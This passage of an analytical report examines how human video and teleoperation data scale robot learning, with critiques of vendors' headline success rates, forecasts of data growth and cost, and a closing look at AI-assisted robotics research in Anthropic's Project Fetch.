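What the data labels captured mattered as well as the number of hours. When the researchers pretrained on wrist movements without finger movements, the policies did poorly on every task, often gripping tools too weakly or closing the hand too soon. A small amount of matched data also had a large effect. Between pretraining and post-training, the team trained the model on 50 hours of people and 4 hours of the robot doing similar tabletop tasks. The model could then fold a shirt 88% of the time and unscrew bottles 55% of the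 time after one robot demonstration of each task and 100 matched human demonstrations. Versions trained without either the large video dataset or the matched data failed.

### DYNA-2's million hours

Dyna Robotics, a Californian company whose robots work in hotels, restaurants and laundromats, extended the range to a million hours in August 2026. Its DYNA-2 model learns to predict both future video and future actions. gmagazine, which reposted a summary of the company's technical report by the news site MarkTechPost, describes a careful design. The nested subsets kept the same proportions from each source, and a fixed set of 100 hours served to measure error on human video. Dyna also tested the models' predictions on recordings of 39 robot tasks, although no robot data had gone into pretraining. It then post-trained each version on 14 tasks, with at most 10 hours of robot data per task, and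 ran them on robots:

| Hours of human video | Error on human recordings | Error on robot recordings | Mean score on 14 robot tasks | Turning a lockbox key |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.180 | 20% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0.057 | 0.174 | 28% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 0.056 | 0.124 | 45% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.054 | 0.117 | 53% | 90% |

Dyna published its exponents, so we can calculate what its power laws imply and compare them with the illustrative 0.2:

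| Exponent | Effect of doubling the data | Effect of ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2, illustration | 13% lower | 37% lower | 32 times |
| 0.0713, DYNA-2 on robot recordings | 5% lower | 15% lower | about 17,000 times |
| 0.0184, DYNA-2 on human recordings | 1% lower | 4% lower | over 10¹⁶ times |

Halving the error on human recordings is impractical at that rate. Part of this error may be impossible to remove, since two people can reach for the same cup in different ways and more data cannot make it possible to predict which way the next person will choose. The share of predictions within a tight tolerance rose from 1.7% to 2.6%, so there was some gain in precision that the average error does not reflect.

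The robot errors don't follow a power law very closely. The fitted curve gives a 15% fall for each tenfold increase in data, but the measured falls were 3%, 29% and 6%, with most of the improvement between 10,000 and 100,000 hours. This makes extrapolation risky. Dyna Robotics (2026) describes a path to 10 million hours. That much data would lower the robot error by another 15% if the fitted curve holds, but by only about 6% if the next step resembles the last one.

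According to the same release, robot performance improves "smoothly and predictably" without reaching a plateau. Results on individual tasks were much less regular. The million-hour version had the best score on only 9 of the 14 tasks. Between 100,000 and a million hours, fetching a requested drink from a fridge stayed at 83%, while the lockbox key went from no successes to 90%. If that 90% counts directly towards the mean, the lockbox task accounts for about 6 of the 8 points gained in this last step. The mean of the other 13 tasks rose only from about 48% to 50% with ten times as much video.

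The release also leads with a rise from 20% to 80–90% in precise manufacturing work. Topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* attributes this figure to one task. The 53% average is a fairer measure of the effect of a million hours across Dyna's tests.

Another of Dyna's experiments is more informative about which data to add. The company held the amount of video with hand-movement labels at 50,000 hours and added video without action labels. The first 1,000 unlabelled hours cut the error on robot recordings from 0.340 to 0.245, and 50,000 hours cut it to 0.120. The error on human recordings rose by 4% over the same range, so a team that tested only on human video would have thrown out data that made the model much better at predicting a robot's actions. With 250,000 labelled hours, adding 750,000 unlabelled hours lowered the robot error by only 16%, so unlabelled video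 also helped less once the model had plenty of data.

JD.com found a similar trend over a smaller range. It trained its JoyAI-RA 0.5 model on 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of a 53,000-hour collection, and topicqueue reports that the score on a real AgiBot robot kept rising. Similar results from two separate companies are better evidence than either result alone. But JD's data covers a tenfold range, compared with Dyna's thousandfold range, so it can't confirm what happens near a million hours.

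### When extra data made the numbers worse

In GEN-0's comparison of datasets, mixing two kinds of data from one partner raised the prediction error. One kind contained recordings of people doing whatever they liked, and the other fell between that and set tasks. The results on dexterous tasks were:

| Partner A's data | Prediction error | Reverse KL |
|---|---:|---:|
| In between | 0.00306 | 0.00189 |
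| Whatever people liked | 0.00306 | 0.00198 |
| Both kinds mixed | 0.00316 | 0.00184 |

The mixture's prediction error was about 3% higher than that of either kind of data alone, and the other two groups of tasks showed the same pattern. The company also measured reverse KL divergence by drawing several actions from the policy for the same moment. This measure gets worse if the actions lie far from the recorded one, and better if they differ from one another. The mixture scored best on it in all three groups, so the policy had probably learned more ways of doing the same thing.

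Generalist AI reports that a policy with low error and low reverse KL tends to do better after ordinary post-training. A policy with high error and low reverse KL may be a better start for reinforcement learning, presumably because practice works best when the robot tries different things. The mixture was therefore a worse start for ordinary post-training but possibly a better one for reinforcement learning. The company doesn't give the datasets' sizes, so the mixture may not have been larger than the datasets it combined.

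Dyna found a clearer failure when it trained models to predict actions but not video. With more data, these models fitted the human recordings too closely and did badly on robot recordings. Models that predicted both actions and video had lower error on all 39 robot tasks, at every amount of data. Physical Intelligence similarly reports that merging its data from robots, people and autonomous runs gave poor results, and that the model needed extra context about each recording to benefit. In both cases, whether the same data helped or hurt depended on how the developer trained on it.

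### Why prediction error is a poor stand-in for success

A better policy can have a higher prediction error. In the earlier example, operators pass a bottle 5 centimetres to its left or right. A policy that always goes straight ahead hits the bottle every time, but it is only 5 centimetres away from each recording, so its average squared error is 25 square centimetres. A policy that picks a side at random never hits the bottle, but it is 10 centimetres away from the recording half the time, which raises its average squared error to 50.

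Zheng and colleagues draw 16 action predictions for each moment and average them before calculating the error. In the bottle example, that average would usually lie close to the middle, so the two policies would get almost the same error. They report that error fell as robot performance improved across their five amounts of data, but this could happen even if more data improved each for separate reasons. Comparing models trained on the same amount of data but with different errors would be a stronger test of whether the error predicts success.

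Success also tends to rise suddenly on tasks with several steps. If a task has five steps and the robot completes each one half the time, it finishes about 3% of attempts, which looks like zero in a short test. At 90% per step it finishes 59%, and at 98% it finishes 90%. This could explain the lockbox result, where the increase in video that raised success from 0% to 90% reduced the error on robot recordings by only 6%. A developer who had stopped at 100,000 hours would reasonably have concluded that human video didn't help with keys.

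Simulated tests can mismeasure the gain from additional data. *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* reports that human video raised the success rate of NVIDIA's real robot from 50% to 70%, while success in a video simulation rose from 64% to 77%. The simulation correctly showed an improvement, but it overstated how often the robot would succeed and understated the gain. Liu and colleagues use an even less direct measure of success, how well their model predicts future video. They find that more human video improves these predictions on both human and robot recordings, but this helps a planner only if the predicted frames are accurate where the hand touches the object.

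### What the headline success rates cover

GR00T 2 has the most impressive results for learning from little robot data. On 50 tasks that the robot hadn't practised, NVIDIA reports average success of 40% with no demonstrations, 71% with one per task and 95% with five. Without demonstrations, the robot completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once. The five demonstrations took less than three minutes of robot time, and adapting the model took about 30 minutes on a gaming graphics card.

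However, NVIDIA chose the 50 tasks from those on which the model already succeeded more than 80% of the time after five demonstrations, according to Infobae, which cites a TechRepublic article. The average after five demonstrations could therefore hardly have been below 80%. If the company had tried 100 tasks, with half at 95% and half at 40%, the average across all 100 would have been 67.5%, but the reported average would have been 95%. The selection affects the other two figures less directly, but tasks that a model learns quickly are probably also easier for it to attempt without help. The rise from 40% to 95% shows that a few demonstrations can be enough on suitable tasks, but not how likely a new task is to be suitable.

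GEN-1's 99% covers even fewer tasks. The averages that Generalist AI reports for it and for the two versions of GEN-0 match the figures for just three:

| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The company calls these simple tasks. It also showed a robot folding 86 T-shirts in a row without help. A robot with a 97% success rate would do that about 7% of the time, so one such run doesn't establish a 99% success rate.

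The dataset grew by about 85% between GEN-0 and GEN-1. If α were 0.2, that growth would cut prediction error by about 12%. The failure rate fell much further, from 36% to 1%. Prediction error and failure rate aren't interchangeable, but the gap suggests that the other changes to GEN-1 mattered more than the new data. In some tests, GEN-1 matched GEN-0's performance with a tenth of the task data, but the other changes may also account for much of that reduction.

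In August 2026, Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported that a robot given one demonstration of a task, with no further training, succeeded 59% of the time across ten tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. Each demonstration lasted 3 to 12 seconds and was placed in the model's 30-second memory. Ten small updates to the model, using five minutes of demonstrations per task, raised the success rate to 83%. On one task, a single update using one minute of data gave a success rate of 66.5%.

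The company describes the tasks as simple and short, and says that skills learned from a demonstration in memory are more brittle than those learned by post-training. It doesn't report how versions of GEN-1.5 with less pretraining data did on the same ten tasks. The model trained for more than eight months, during which the developers changed its design several times, so we can't credit the 59% to data volume alone. We also can't compare the 59% directly with GR00T 2's 71%, because NVIDIA updated its model with the demonstration and tested it on preselected tasks.

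Software around a model can also raise its success rate without new training data. When NVIDIA added a second model that divides a job into steps and checks progress, GR00T 2 succeeded in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts at assembling each of three kinds of toy. Without the second model, it succeeded in 71 to 84.

### Who has checked the results

Generalist AI, Dyna and NVIDIA each ran and scored their own tests. Their results may still be right, but small choices in a test can change a score a lot. topicqueue describes an independent check of LeWorldModel, a planning model from a team that includes the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The paper and the published settings specified different distances to the goal and different step limits. The same trained model scored 14% under one set of rules and 84% under the other. It scored 8% when the testers changed only how they constructed the goal.

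Dyna has released no model, code or dataset for DYNA-2. Outsiders could still repeat part of its experiment, because 27 of the 39 robot tasks come from a public dataset called xdof ABC, but they would first have to train their own models on large amounts of human video. Xiaomi, by contrast, published both its test scripts and its model, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, which it pretrained on more than 100,000 hours of data from handheld grippers. Other laboratories can therefore rerun the tests and check the model's scores on simulated benchmarks.

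At customer sites that neither model had seen, DYNA-2 met the standard for production work 87% of the time, compared with 46% for the older DYNA-1. The graders were on-site operators who hadn't worked on the models. In Dyna's own building, both models had passed nearly 100% of the time. Because the two models differ in design, the comparison doesn't measure the value of extra data, but it does show that in-house tests can miss a large difference between models when both score close to 100%.

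Shared benchmarks could make results easier to compare. NVIDIA and the South Korean start-up RLWRLD have introduced DexBench, a set of 15 tasks in retail, logistics, manufacturing and hospitality, according to SBS's *엔비디아, 2세대 로봇 두뇌 공개…"시연 5번에 95% 성공"*. One of its creators also sells the models it will rank, so results from other laboratories will be more credible. NVIDIA plans to release GR00T 2 in December 2026. Outside teams will then be able to give it five demonstrations of tasks they choose, including the kind that NVIDIA's 80% rule excluded.

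## Estimating how fast robot data can grow

A forecast of robot data has to count three kinds of recording separately: robots' movements, people's movements recorded with handheld or worn devices, and video of people's bare hands. They differ in price and in how quickly companies can collect them. A combined total would mostly reflect the cheapest kind, video of bare hands.

### The largest collections by date

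Several of the totals below have not appeared earlier in this report. In Davison's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, Karl Pertsch, one of the organisers of Open X-Embodiment, estimates that its pooled data comes to about 2,000 hours. The data company Scale AI told Davison that it had collected over 100,000 hours in 2025, some with human operators and some with robots working on their own. Tom's Hardware Italia's *Perché dovresti sapere cos'è DreamDojo* describes a video collection from a group led by NVIDIA. The total for Mifeng, a data company that grew out of the robot maker AgiBot, comes from 易's *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (2026), an investigation for the Chinese business site Huxiu.

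| Date | Collection | Robot hours | Handheld or worn device | Human video |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | Open X-Embodiment | 2,000 | | |
| 2024 | *π0*'s training data | 10,000 | | |
| January 2025 | Ambi Robotics, parcels only | over 200,000 | | |
| 2025 | AgiBot World | 2,976 | | |
| 2025 | Scale AI | over 100,000 | | |
| November 2025 | Generalist AI | | 270,000 | |
| February 2026 | DreamDojo-HV | | | 44,000 |
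| April 2026 | Generalist AI | | over 500,000 | |
| 2026 | ABC-130K | 3,553 | | |
| August 2026 | Dyna Robotics | | | over 1 million |
| August 2026 | Mifeng, device types not separated | | | over 1 million |
| September 2026 | Lightwheel AI, open release | | | 100,000 |
| November 2026 | GR00T 2's training data | 23,500 | 10,184 | 402,730 |
| November 2026 | NVIDIA's Human-1M | | | 1 million |

The Lightwheel figure, from *Ep#102* (Paxton, 2026), is slightly above the 90,000 hours the company had planned. The large private totals are the companies' own claims.

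Four series have at least two points that can be compared, though each has a flaw:

| Series | Start | End | Growth | Implied doubling time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Open robot data, including pools | 2,000 (2023) | 3,553 (2026) | 1.8 times | 3.6 years |
| Open robot data, single projects | 350 (DROID, 2024) | 3,553 (2026) | 10 times | 7 months |
| Worn devices, Generalist AI | 270,000 (Nov 2025) | 500,000 (Apr 2026) | 1.9 times | 6 months |
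| Human video, NVIDIA | 44,000 (Feb 2026) | 1 million (Nov 2026) | 23 times | 2 months |

The first two series end with the same dataset. Open robot data doubled every 3.6 years if the starting point is a pool from many laboratories, or every seven months if it is one project's own recordings. Pertsch's account would make growth look even faster, because he says the largest research datasets around 2023 held a few tens of hours. But Google's RT-1 dataset from 2022 already had 130,000 episodes, which would be about 390 hours if its episodes averaged the same length as AgiBot World's.

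Generalist AI's series has only two points, which fit a steady 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, the next doubling would take about a year and the one after that two years. Generalist AI described its weekly output as accelerating, but it has published no later total to confirm this. In August, CzechCrunch's *Vědci opustili skvělé kariéry a plní si miliardový sen* still reported over half a million hours. Even without acceleration, the total would have been nearly 700,000 by then, which is consistent with "over half a million".

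NVIDIA's 23-fold rise comes from comparing one project's dataset with the company's whole collection, and NVIDIA may already have had other video in February. A company can also buy a large collection in a single deal, and the resulting jump is a poor guide to the next year's growth. None of the four series is long and consistent enough to establish a trend.

Industry totals are no more reliable. Gasgoo's *The Second Half of Embodied AI* (2026) puts the world's stock of high-quality physical interaction data at 500,000 hours in early 2026, and reports that the largest totals before that year barely exceeded 100,000 hours. But Generalist AI had reported 270,000 hours in November 2025. The 100,000-hour figure either excludes private collections or uses a stricter definition of quality than the companies do.

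Growth is also harder to estimate when sources count clips instead of hours. AgiBot World contains 1,001,552 episodes in 2,976 hours, an average of 10.7 seconds each. 易 reports that people had uploaded 37.5 million videos through Figure's Index app by October 2026. That would be about 111,000 hours if the videos averaged the same length as AgiBot World's episodes, or 625,000 hours if they averaged a minute.

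### Where the 100,000-year gap comes from

Goldberg's 100,000 years is the time a person would need to read or view the data used to train a large vision-language model. He cites a November 2024 post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence for the conversion. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg describes the figure slightly differently, as the time needed to read all the text on the internet.

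The number is plausible for text alone. At 250 words a minute without stopping, a person would read 131 million words a year, or about 13 trillion in 100,000 years. That is roughly 17 trillion tokens, and Potter says the biggest current models are trained on tens of trillions.

When Goldberg wrote, the largest reported teleoperation dataset held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had collected in under a year. He calculated that, at that rate, collecting a robot dataset the size of ChatGPT's would take 100,000 years. This estimate assumes that the whole field will keep collecting about one year of data per year.

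Collection has become much faster since then. A hundred thousand years is about 877 million hours. Generalist AI collects 10,000 hours a week, or 520,000 a year, and would need about 1,700 years to reach that total. *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* (Yang, 2026) reports that Micro1, a Californian company that pays people to film their chores, receives over 160,000 hours of video a month. At that rate, collecting 877 million hours would take about 460 years, or over 900 if Micro1 could use only half the footage.

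The time is much shorter if the collection grows by a constant percentage each year than if it adds a fixed number of hours. A collection that starts at 1 million hours and doubles every year passes 877 million in just under ten years. At 50% growth a year, it would take about 17 years. Potter reports that language datasets have doubled every six months since the early 2010s, and at that rate it would take about five years. We can't tell from the series above which of these rates is realistic.

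The time needed also depends on how much data a developer starts with. Goldberg's definition requires video combined with robot motor commands, which rules out head-camera video and arguably recordings from worn devices. If a developer started with GR00T 2's 23,500 teleoperated hours and doubled the total every year, reaching 877 million hours would take about 15 years. Starting with Ambi's 200,000 hours would shorten this to about 12 years, but all of those hours come from parcel sorting.

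### How much data robots might need

Nobody has shown that robots need as much data as language models. Goldberg expects them to need more, because physical skill is more complex than language. On the other hand, most robot policies start from a web-trained model, which may reduce what the robot data has to teach. Other people in the industry have very different targets in mind:

| Estimate | Hours | At 10,000 hours a week | At 5 million hours a year | Doubling every year |
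|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gao Jiyang, upper end | 10 million | 17 years | 2 years | 3 years |
| Founder of Mifeng | 100 million | 190 years | 20 years | 7 years |
| Goldberg | 877 million | 1,700 years | 175 years | 10 years |
| Vineet Velmurugan | 12 billion | 24,000 years | 2,500 years | 14 years |

Each calculation starts from 1 million hours. JD.com plans to record 5 million hours in its first year of filming people at work.

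Gao, who runs the Chinese robot company Xinghaitu, also starts from the training data of language models but arrives at 1 to 10 million hours, about a hundredth of Goldberg's figure or less. Gasgoo doesn't give his method, but a different conversion could explain the difference. Two arms recorded 50 times a second generate about 2.5 million action numbers an hour. If each number counts as a token, 17 trillion tokens equal about 7 million hours. Neither conversion measures how much a robot learns from an hour of data. Successive action numbers are nearly identical, so counting each one overstates the information, and reading time has no clear connection to learning to hold a cup.

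Velmurugan, who heads robot learning at the data company Encord, thinks a home robot needs five times as much data as all of YouTube, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a Business Insider report. The research firm Omdia estimates that YouTube held 280,000 years of video at the end of 2025, so the robot would need 1.4 million years, or about 12 billion hours. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds only 35,000 years of video, which would lower the requirement to about 1.5 billion hours.

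Most of these people benefit if others accept their numbers. Encord, Mifeng and Micro1 sell data services, and Micro1's vice president, Arian Sadeghi, told Yang that robots probably need "billions of hours". Goldberg proposes engineered robots as the answer to the gap, and he co-founded a company that sells them. Gao promises a breakthrough within a range that his company plans to reach in three years.

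With yearly doubling, reaching a target ten times higher takes only 3.3 more years, whereas at a constant rate it takes about ten times as long. A poor estimate of the target therefore matters much less to a forecaster who expects growth to continue than to a developer with a fixed budget.

### What limits each source

The number of robots and operators, and the time both spend idle, limit how much data teleoperation can produce. At four hours a day for 300 days, one robot produces 1,200 hours a year, so 877 million hours would take about 730,000 robot-years. Spread over ten years, that is 73,000 robots working at once. If each lasted three years, developers would need about 244,000 in total. The robot maker Leju sold 577 of its main humanoid in 2025. People's Daily Online reports that a new production line in Guangdong can make 10,000 humanoids a year. At that rate, the line would take about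 24 years to build 244,000 robots.

Four hours a day is also optimistic. The Wuhan training centre gets 2.2 usable hours per robot from an eight-hour shift, whereas Goldberg says in the UC Berkeley News interview published by The Robot Report that eight hours of teleoperation gives eight hours of data. At the annual output Shijingshan reports for its 100 robots, the target would take 3 million robot-years.

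*What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* (2026), an analysis from the newsletter *Inside China's Machine*, found an even lower average at AgiBot's data factory. A reporter saw one station record about 200 clips in a day, or 36 minutes of data. The whole factory had collected about a million clips in nine months, or about 3,700 a day. With 100 robots, each would average 6.6 minutes of data a day. The newsletter attributes the difference to repairs, rebuilt scenes, missing staff and robots waiting between tasks.

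The estimate of 6.6 minutes may be too low, because the nine months include the factory's early period and the reported million may leave out internal recordings. The staffing figures are more certain. By May 2026, AgiBot's site had at least one collector for each of its 200 machines, and some tasks needed a second person to reset the scene. Another site, in Shandong, had 33 collectors for 31 robots. Buying more robots therefore requires hiring at least as many people.

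Handheld and worn devices are much easier to supply. Mifeng had built 20,000 sets when it announced its million hours, an average of 50 hours per set. Many sets were probably new, but the number built still shows that devices were not scarce. It is harder to find people in varied workplaces who will use them carefully for months.

The number of available people hardly limits the collection of human video. JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours within two years from up to 600,000 participants, or about 17 hours each. Rest of World describes Gao Bo, a woman in her fifties who films herself doing chores for six hours a day. She would reach 17 hours on her third day. Even if reviewers rejected half the footage, each participant would need to film for only 33 hours. According to Gasgoo's *Tech Giants Turn to “Crowdsourced Data Collection” to Train Robots*, JD.com's centre in Suqian has room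 for nearly 10,000 people at once. If 10,000 people each produced four usable hours a day there for 250 days, they would produce all 10 million hours.

Money, rejected footage and repetition therefore limit growth long before headcount does. Li Zhongyu, a roboticist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, told 易 that repeating one video a hundred thousand times might add up to 100,000 hours but would add little useful information. Footage from ten thousand people in one centre would also be repetitive, though less so, because they would share the same rooms and objects.

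Failures and rescues limit autonomous collection, sales limit deployed fleets, and pools grow only when other organisations release more recordings.

### What a usable hour costs

Published wages, prices and equipment costs allow rough estimates for most sources. The dollar figures use 6.78 yuan to the dollar:

| Source and basis | Yuan per usable hour | Dollars per usable hour |
|---|---:|---:|
| Teleoperation, Chinese market price | 500–1,000 | 74–147 |
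| Teleoperation, AgiBot's busy station | 740–890 | 109–131 |
| Teleoperation, AgiBot's factory average | 3,990–4,800 | 588–708 |
| Teleoperation, Wuhan, estimate | 330–1,160 | 49–171 |
| Teleoperation, $8,000 station, estimate | 90–580 | 13–85 |
| Autonomous collection, estimate | 47–220 | 7–32 |
| Handheld device or head camera, Chinese market price | 100–300 | 15–44 |
| Human video, wages only, half rejected | 68–270 | 10–40 |
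| Human video after full processing | 600–800 | 88–118 |
| Deployed fleet | no published figure | no published figure |

The two AgiBot rows come from *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*. They count wages of 21 to 26 yuan an hour and the 308,100-yuan price of a humanoid spread over a three-year life, but leave out annotation, inspection and premises. One usable hour of data takes 13 to 16 hours of a collector's time at the busy station and 68 to 86 at the factory's average rate. At the average rate, the idle robot costs more than the labour.

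The Wuhan estimate assumes the same wages and robot life, and uses that centre's reported output. Labour costs 118 to 146 yuan per usable hour and the robot about 215. The upper figure adds 800 yuan for the site, and may count the robots twice if the site's price included them. The estimate for the $8,000 station assumes that wages are $5 to $20 an hour and that between a quarter and a half of each shift becomes usable data. A cheap robot greatly lowers the cost, but a developer still has to pay for checking the data and for rooms.

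The estimate for autonomous collection assumes that one person looks after five robots, each as expensive as Leju's and running for seven hours of an eight-hour shift. An hour of attempts costs about 45 yuan. An hour of successful attempts costs 47 yuan if 96% of attempts succeed, and up to 220 yuan if only 21% do. These costs apply only to tasks that the robot can already do and reset.

Footage is cheap to collect, but processing it adds to the cost. Yang gives wages of $5 to $20 an hour, depending on the region, and quotes Ravi Rajalingam, founder of the annotation company Objectways, as saying that only about half of submissions are usable. If the company pays for every submission, each usable hour costs twice as much in wages. Some workers cost much less. 易 interviewed a sewing worker in a clothing factory who gets an extra 10 yuan ($1.50) an hour for wearing a camera during her normal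 job.

Mifeng's platform pays only for accepted footage, at a base rate of 20 yuan an hour plus a bonus of up to 25 yuan for people who submit a lot in a day. It also charges 19 to 39 yuan a day to rent the device. At the base rate, contributors need almost two hours of accepted footage to cover a day's rent at the higher price. 易 filmed household tasks for half an hour, had just over 20 minutes accepted and received less than 10 yuan.

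Processing footage costs far more than capturing it. An unnamed industry expert told the newsletter ChinaTalk that capturing an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan and preparing it for training costs another 500 to 700 yuan, according to EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026). This conflicts with 易's market price of 100 to 300 yuan, unless most footage is sold with only light processing. One anonymous estimate is weak evidence, but if it is roughly right, fully processed human video costs about as much as teleoperated data. Collecting data without robots would then save the most money for developers who can train on nearly raw video.

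Paying contributors 20 yuan an hour for JD.com's 10 million hours of data would cost about $29 million, while fully processing the data would cost $740 million to $1 billion. So JD.com's processing budget will probably determine how much of the data gets detailed labels.

Closing the 100,000-year gap would take about 877 million hours of data. At 100 to 300 yuan an hour, that many hours of human recordings would cost $13 billion to $39 billion, which is comparable to the $33.4 billion that Inc. Russia says robotics companies raised in the first half of 2026. Teleoperation would cost $65 billion to $129 billion at market prices, and over $500 billion at AgiBot's factory average. The industry could plausibly afford enough video to match Goldberg's number within a decade or two, but matching it with recordings of a robot's own movements would be much harder.

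### Demand and the case for fast growth

Customers are ordering much more than they did a year ago. Velmurugan told Business Insider that requests to Encord for robot data had grown about tenfold in a year, and that customers who used to order 1,000 hours now ask for 10,000 or 100,000. The Chinese motion-capture company Noitom told 易 that single orders were growing from tens of thousands of hours towards a million.

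Investors are paying for much of this. Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (2026) reports that Chinese embodied AI companies raised 93.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier, and lists large-scale data collection among the three main uses of the money. Inc. Russia reports that Shift, which pays over 35,000 people in 15 countries to film themselves, had spent about $10 million on contributors in 2026. Shift pays at most $30 an hour, so that would buy at least 333,000 hours.

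The equipment is getting cheaper as well. In February 2026, researchers at Ant Group proposed that people could film with an ordinary smartphone on a neck mount while software selects and labels the footage. Deployment could eventually make robot hours cheaper too. Pertsch told Davison that their cost will fall quickly once robots do paid work while they record, because the work will subsidise the data.

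Chinese governments support the more expensive sources. Local governments ordered over 1 billion yuan of data-collection robots in 2025, according to Gasgoo's *The "Data Thirst" of Embodied Intelligence, Is There a Solution?* People's Daily Online reports that China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 includes training environments for robots. State-owned China Mobile and Daimeng Robotics plan to recruit collectors through China Mobile's shops and aim for 1 million hours a year.

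By 易's account, the middle forecast from the brokerage Zheshang Securities has the Chinese market for robot data growing from 2.1 billion yuan in 2026 to 19.3 billion in 2027 and 174.1 billion in 2030. First-person video accounts for 102.8 billion of the 2030 total. At 100 yuan an hour, that would buy over a billion hours of video in 2030 alone, more than Goldberg's entire target. The forecast also assumes that prices will fall, which would mean even more hours. The 2030 total is about $26 billion, over half of what the research firm Mordor Intelligence expects the market for all AI training data to reach in 2031. The forecast therefore shows how much data customers would have to want for the market to grow this fast, but it is weak evidence that they will want that much.

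### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Many suppliers may not make enough money to keep expanding. AgiBot's busy station produces an hour of data for 740 to 890 yuan and buyers pay 500 to 1,000, which leaves little or nothing for annotation and buildings. Buyers of human video often specify the lighting, background and movements they want, and exclusive contracts may stop the supplier from selling the same footage again. Sam Padilla, who closed his data company Eidon AI, told Business Insider that a technical shortage doesn't automatically make a good business. He blamed logistics, upfront payments and low margins for the closure.

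Public money could also run out. In *Data Hunger*, Xiong notes that China's National Development and Reform Commission warned of a bubble in humanoid robots in November 2025. Xiong compares the building of data centres for robots with China's early support for electric cars, which produced a globally competitive industry but also many surplus factories. According to *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, data-collection customers provided 44.94% of revenue from Leju's main humanoid in 2025, and the buyers Leju named included municipal development companies and a state research institute. If public buyers like these stop buying, teleoperation capacity could stall quickly.

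Repetition makes hour counts grow faster than useful data. Zhu Xing, head of the robotics company Ant Lingbo, complained to Gasgoo that repetition is high across the industry. As recordings of ordinary chores become easy to buy, 易 expects their price to fall while recordings of rare or complex work keep a premium. One of Shift's contributors repairs old aircraft engines in his garage in Turkey. Far fewer people can record work like his than can film themselves wiping a table, so the most valuable hours will probably grow much more slowly than the total.

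The biggest uncertainty is whether customers will want all these hours. Siddharth Ramakrishnan of Scale Venture Partners warned that nobody knows how much data reliable robots need. If they need less than expected, suppliers lose orders, and if they need more, investors may give up before the robots are ready to sell. Puneet Jindal, co-founder of the annotation company Labellerr AI, told Yang that even robotics laboratories don't know what data they will need in 12 months. He expects human video to be a priority for three years, but thinks better simulation or software that turns YouTube videos into first-person footage could replace it. The roboticist Alan Fern told Rest of World that the idea of scaling up such data is "very unproven".

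The falling return on each extra hour will also discourage buyers, because each doubling of the data costs twice as much as the one before. In the last year of the ten-year path to 877 million hours, the collection would grow by over 400 million hours. At today's prices for human video, that would cost $6 billion to $19 billion, so robots would need to bring in a lot of money by then.

Human video will probably keep growing fastest over the next two years, because companies have already raised the money and found the people. If JD.com reaches 10 million hours by April 2028, the largest known collection will have grown tenfold in 17 months, doubling about every five months. Reaching only half that amount would still mean doubling about every seven months. JD.com also plans to collect 1 million hours from robots, which is harder. Doing that in one year would take over 800 robots each producing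 four hours a day for 300 days, or about 3,400 robots at Shijingshan's reported annual output per robot.

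## Whether AI-run robotics research would face the same limit

The forecasts above assume that people plan the recordings, write the training code and interpret the results. AI systems already do some of this work and may come to do nearly all of it, much faster than people can. Robots would still need physical experience, but it isn't obvious whether they would collect it at the same pace as before.

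AI-run robotics research would probably face a limit too. If a robot takes a minute to fold a towel, using a faster model to plan the experiment doesn't make the folding any faster. Grippers also wear down, objects fall where the arm can't reach them, and a single success is weak evidence of how the robot will perform over the next hundred attempts.

The limit could still matter less than it seems. AI could reduce the need for real-world data by learning a skill from fewer examples, choosing more useful recordings and practising in simulation. It could also raise the limit by supervising more robots, directing large numbers of human collectors and helping to build more robots.

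### What faster thinking saves

A simple formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, gives the overall gain when only part of a job gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share goes. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 60 spent on reading, planning, coding and analysis and 40 on running robots. If AI does the first part ten times faster, the project takes 6 + 40 = 46 days, which is about 2.2 times faster. Even if that part took no time, the 40 days of robot work would remain, so the project could go at most 2.5 times faster.

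| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share goes 10 times faster | Upper limit |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The limit holds only if the robot work stays at 40 days. If AI also halved the number of robot runs needed, the project would take 6 + 20 = 26 days. If the developer then spread those runs over four robots, it would take 11 days. Halving the robot runs shortens the original project by a fifth but the 46-day one by over two-fifths, so a developer with fast AI researchers has more reason to reduce robot time.

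### A robot dog and a beach ball

The share f varies widely between jobs, as Anthropic found when it tested how much its model Claude helps people use an unfamiliar robot. In *Project Fetch* (2025), Anthropic randomly split eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four and gave each team a day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

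Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude believed some wrong information online and gave up on the easiest method until the organisers gave them a hint. Because of that hint, the measured gap between the teams is probably too small.

In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the programming tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, which worked by itself except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands.

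| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Four tasks that all completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9.6 minutes |
| Five tasks, including detecting the ball | not all completed | 264 minutes | 12.1 minutes |
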